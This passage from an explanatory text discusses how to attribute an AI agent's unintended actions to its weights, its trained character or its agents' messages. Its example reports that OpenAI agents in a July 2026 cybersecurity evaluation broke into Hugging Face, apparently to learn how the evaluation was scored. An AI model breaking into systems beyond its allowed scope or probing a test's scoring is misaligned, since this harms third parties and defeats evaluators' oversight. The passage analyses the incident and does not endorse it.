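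All three units matter when an AI agent, a model that takes actions by itself, does something its developers didn't intend. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. This psychological explanation would explain the break-in and suggests that agents who already knew the scoring would act differently. But the record of what the agents did and wrote can't by itself establish that the motive caused the break-in, or whether the motive came from the weights, the trained character or the agents' messages to one another.
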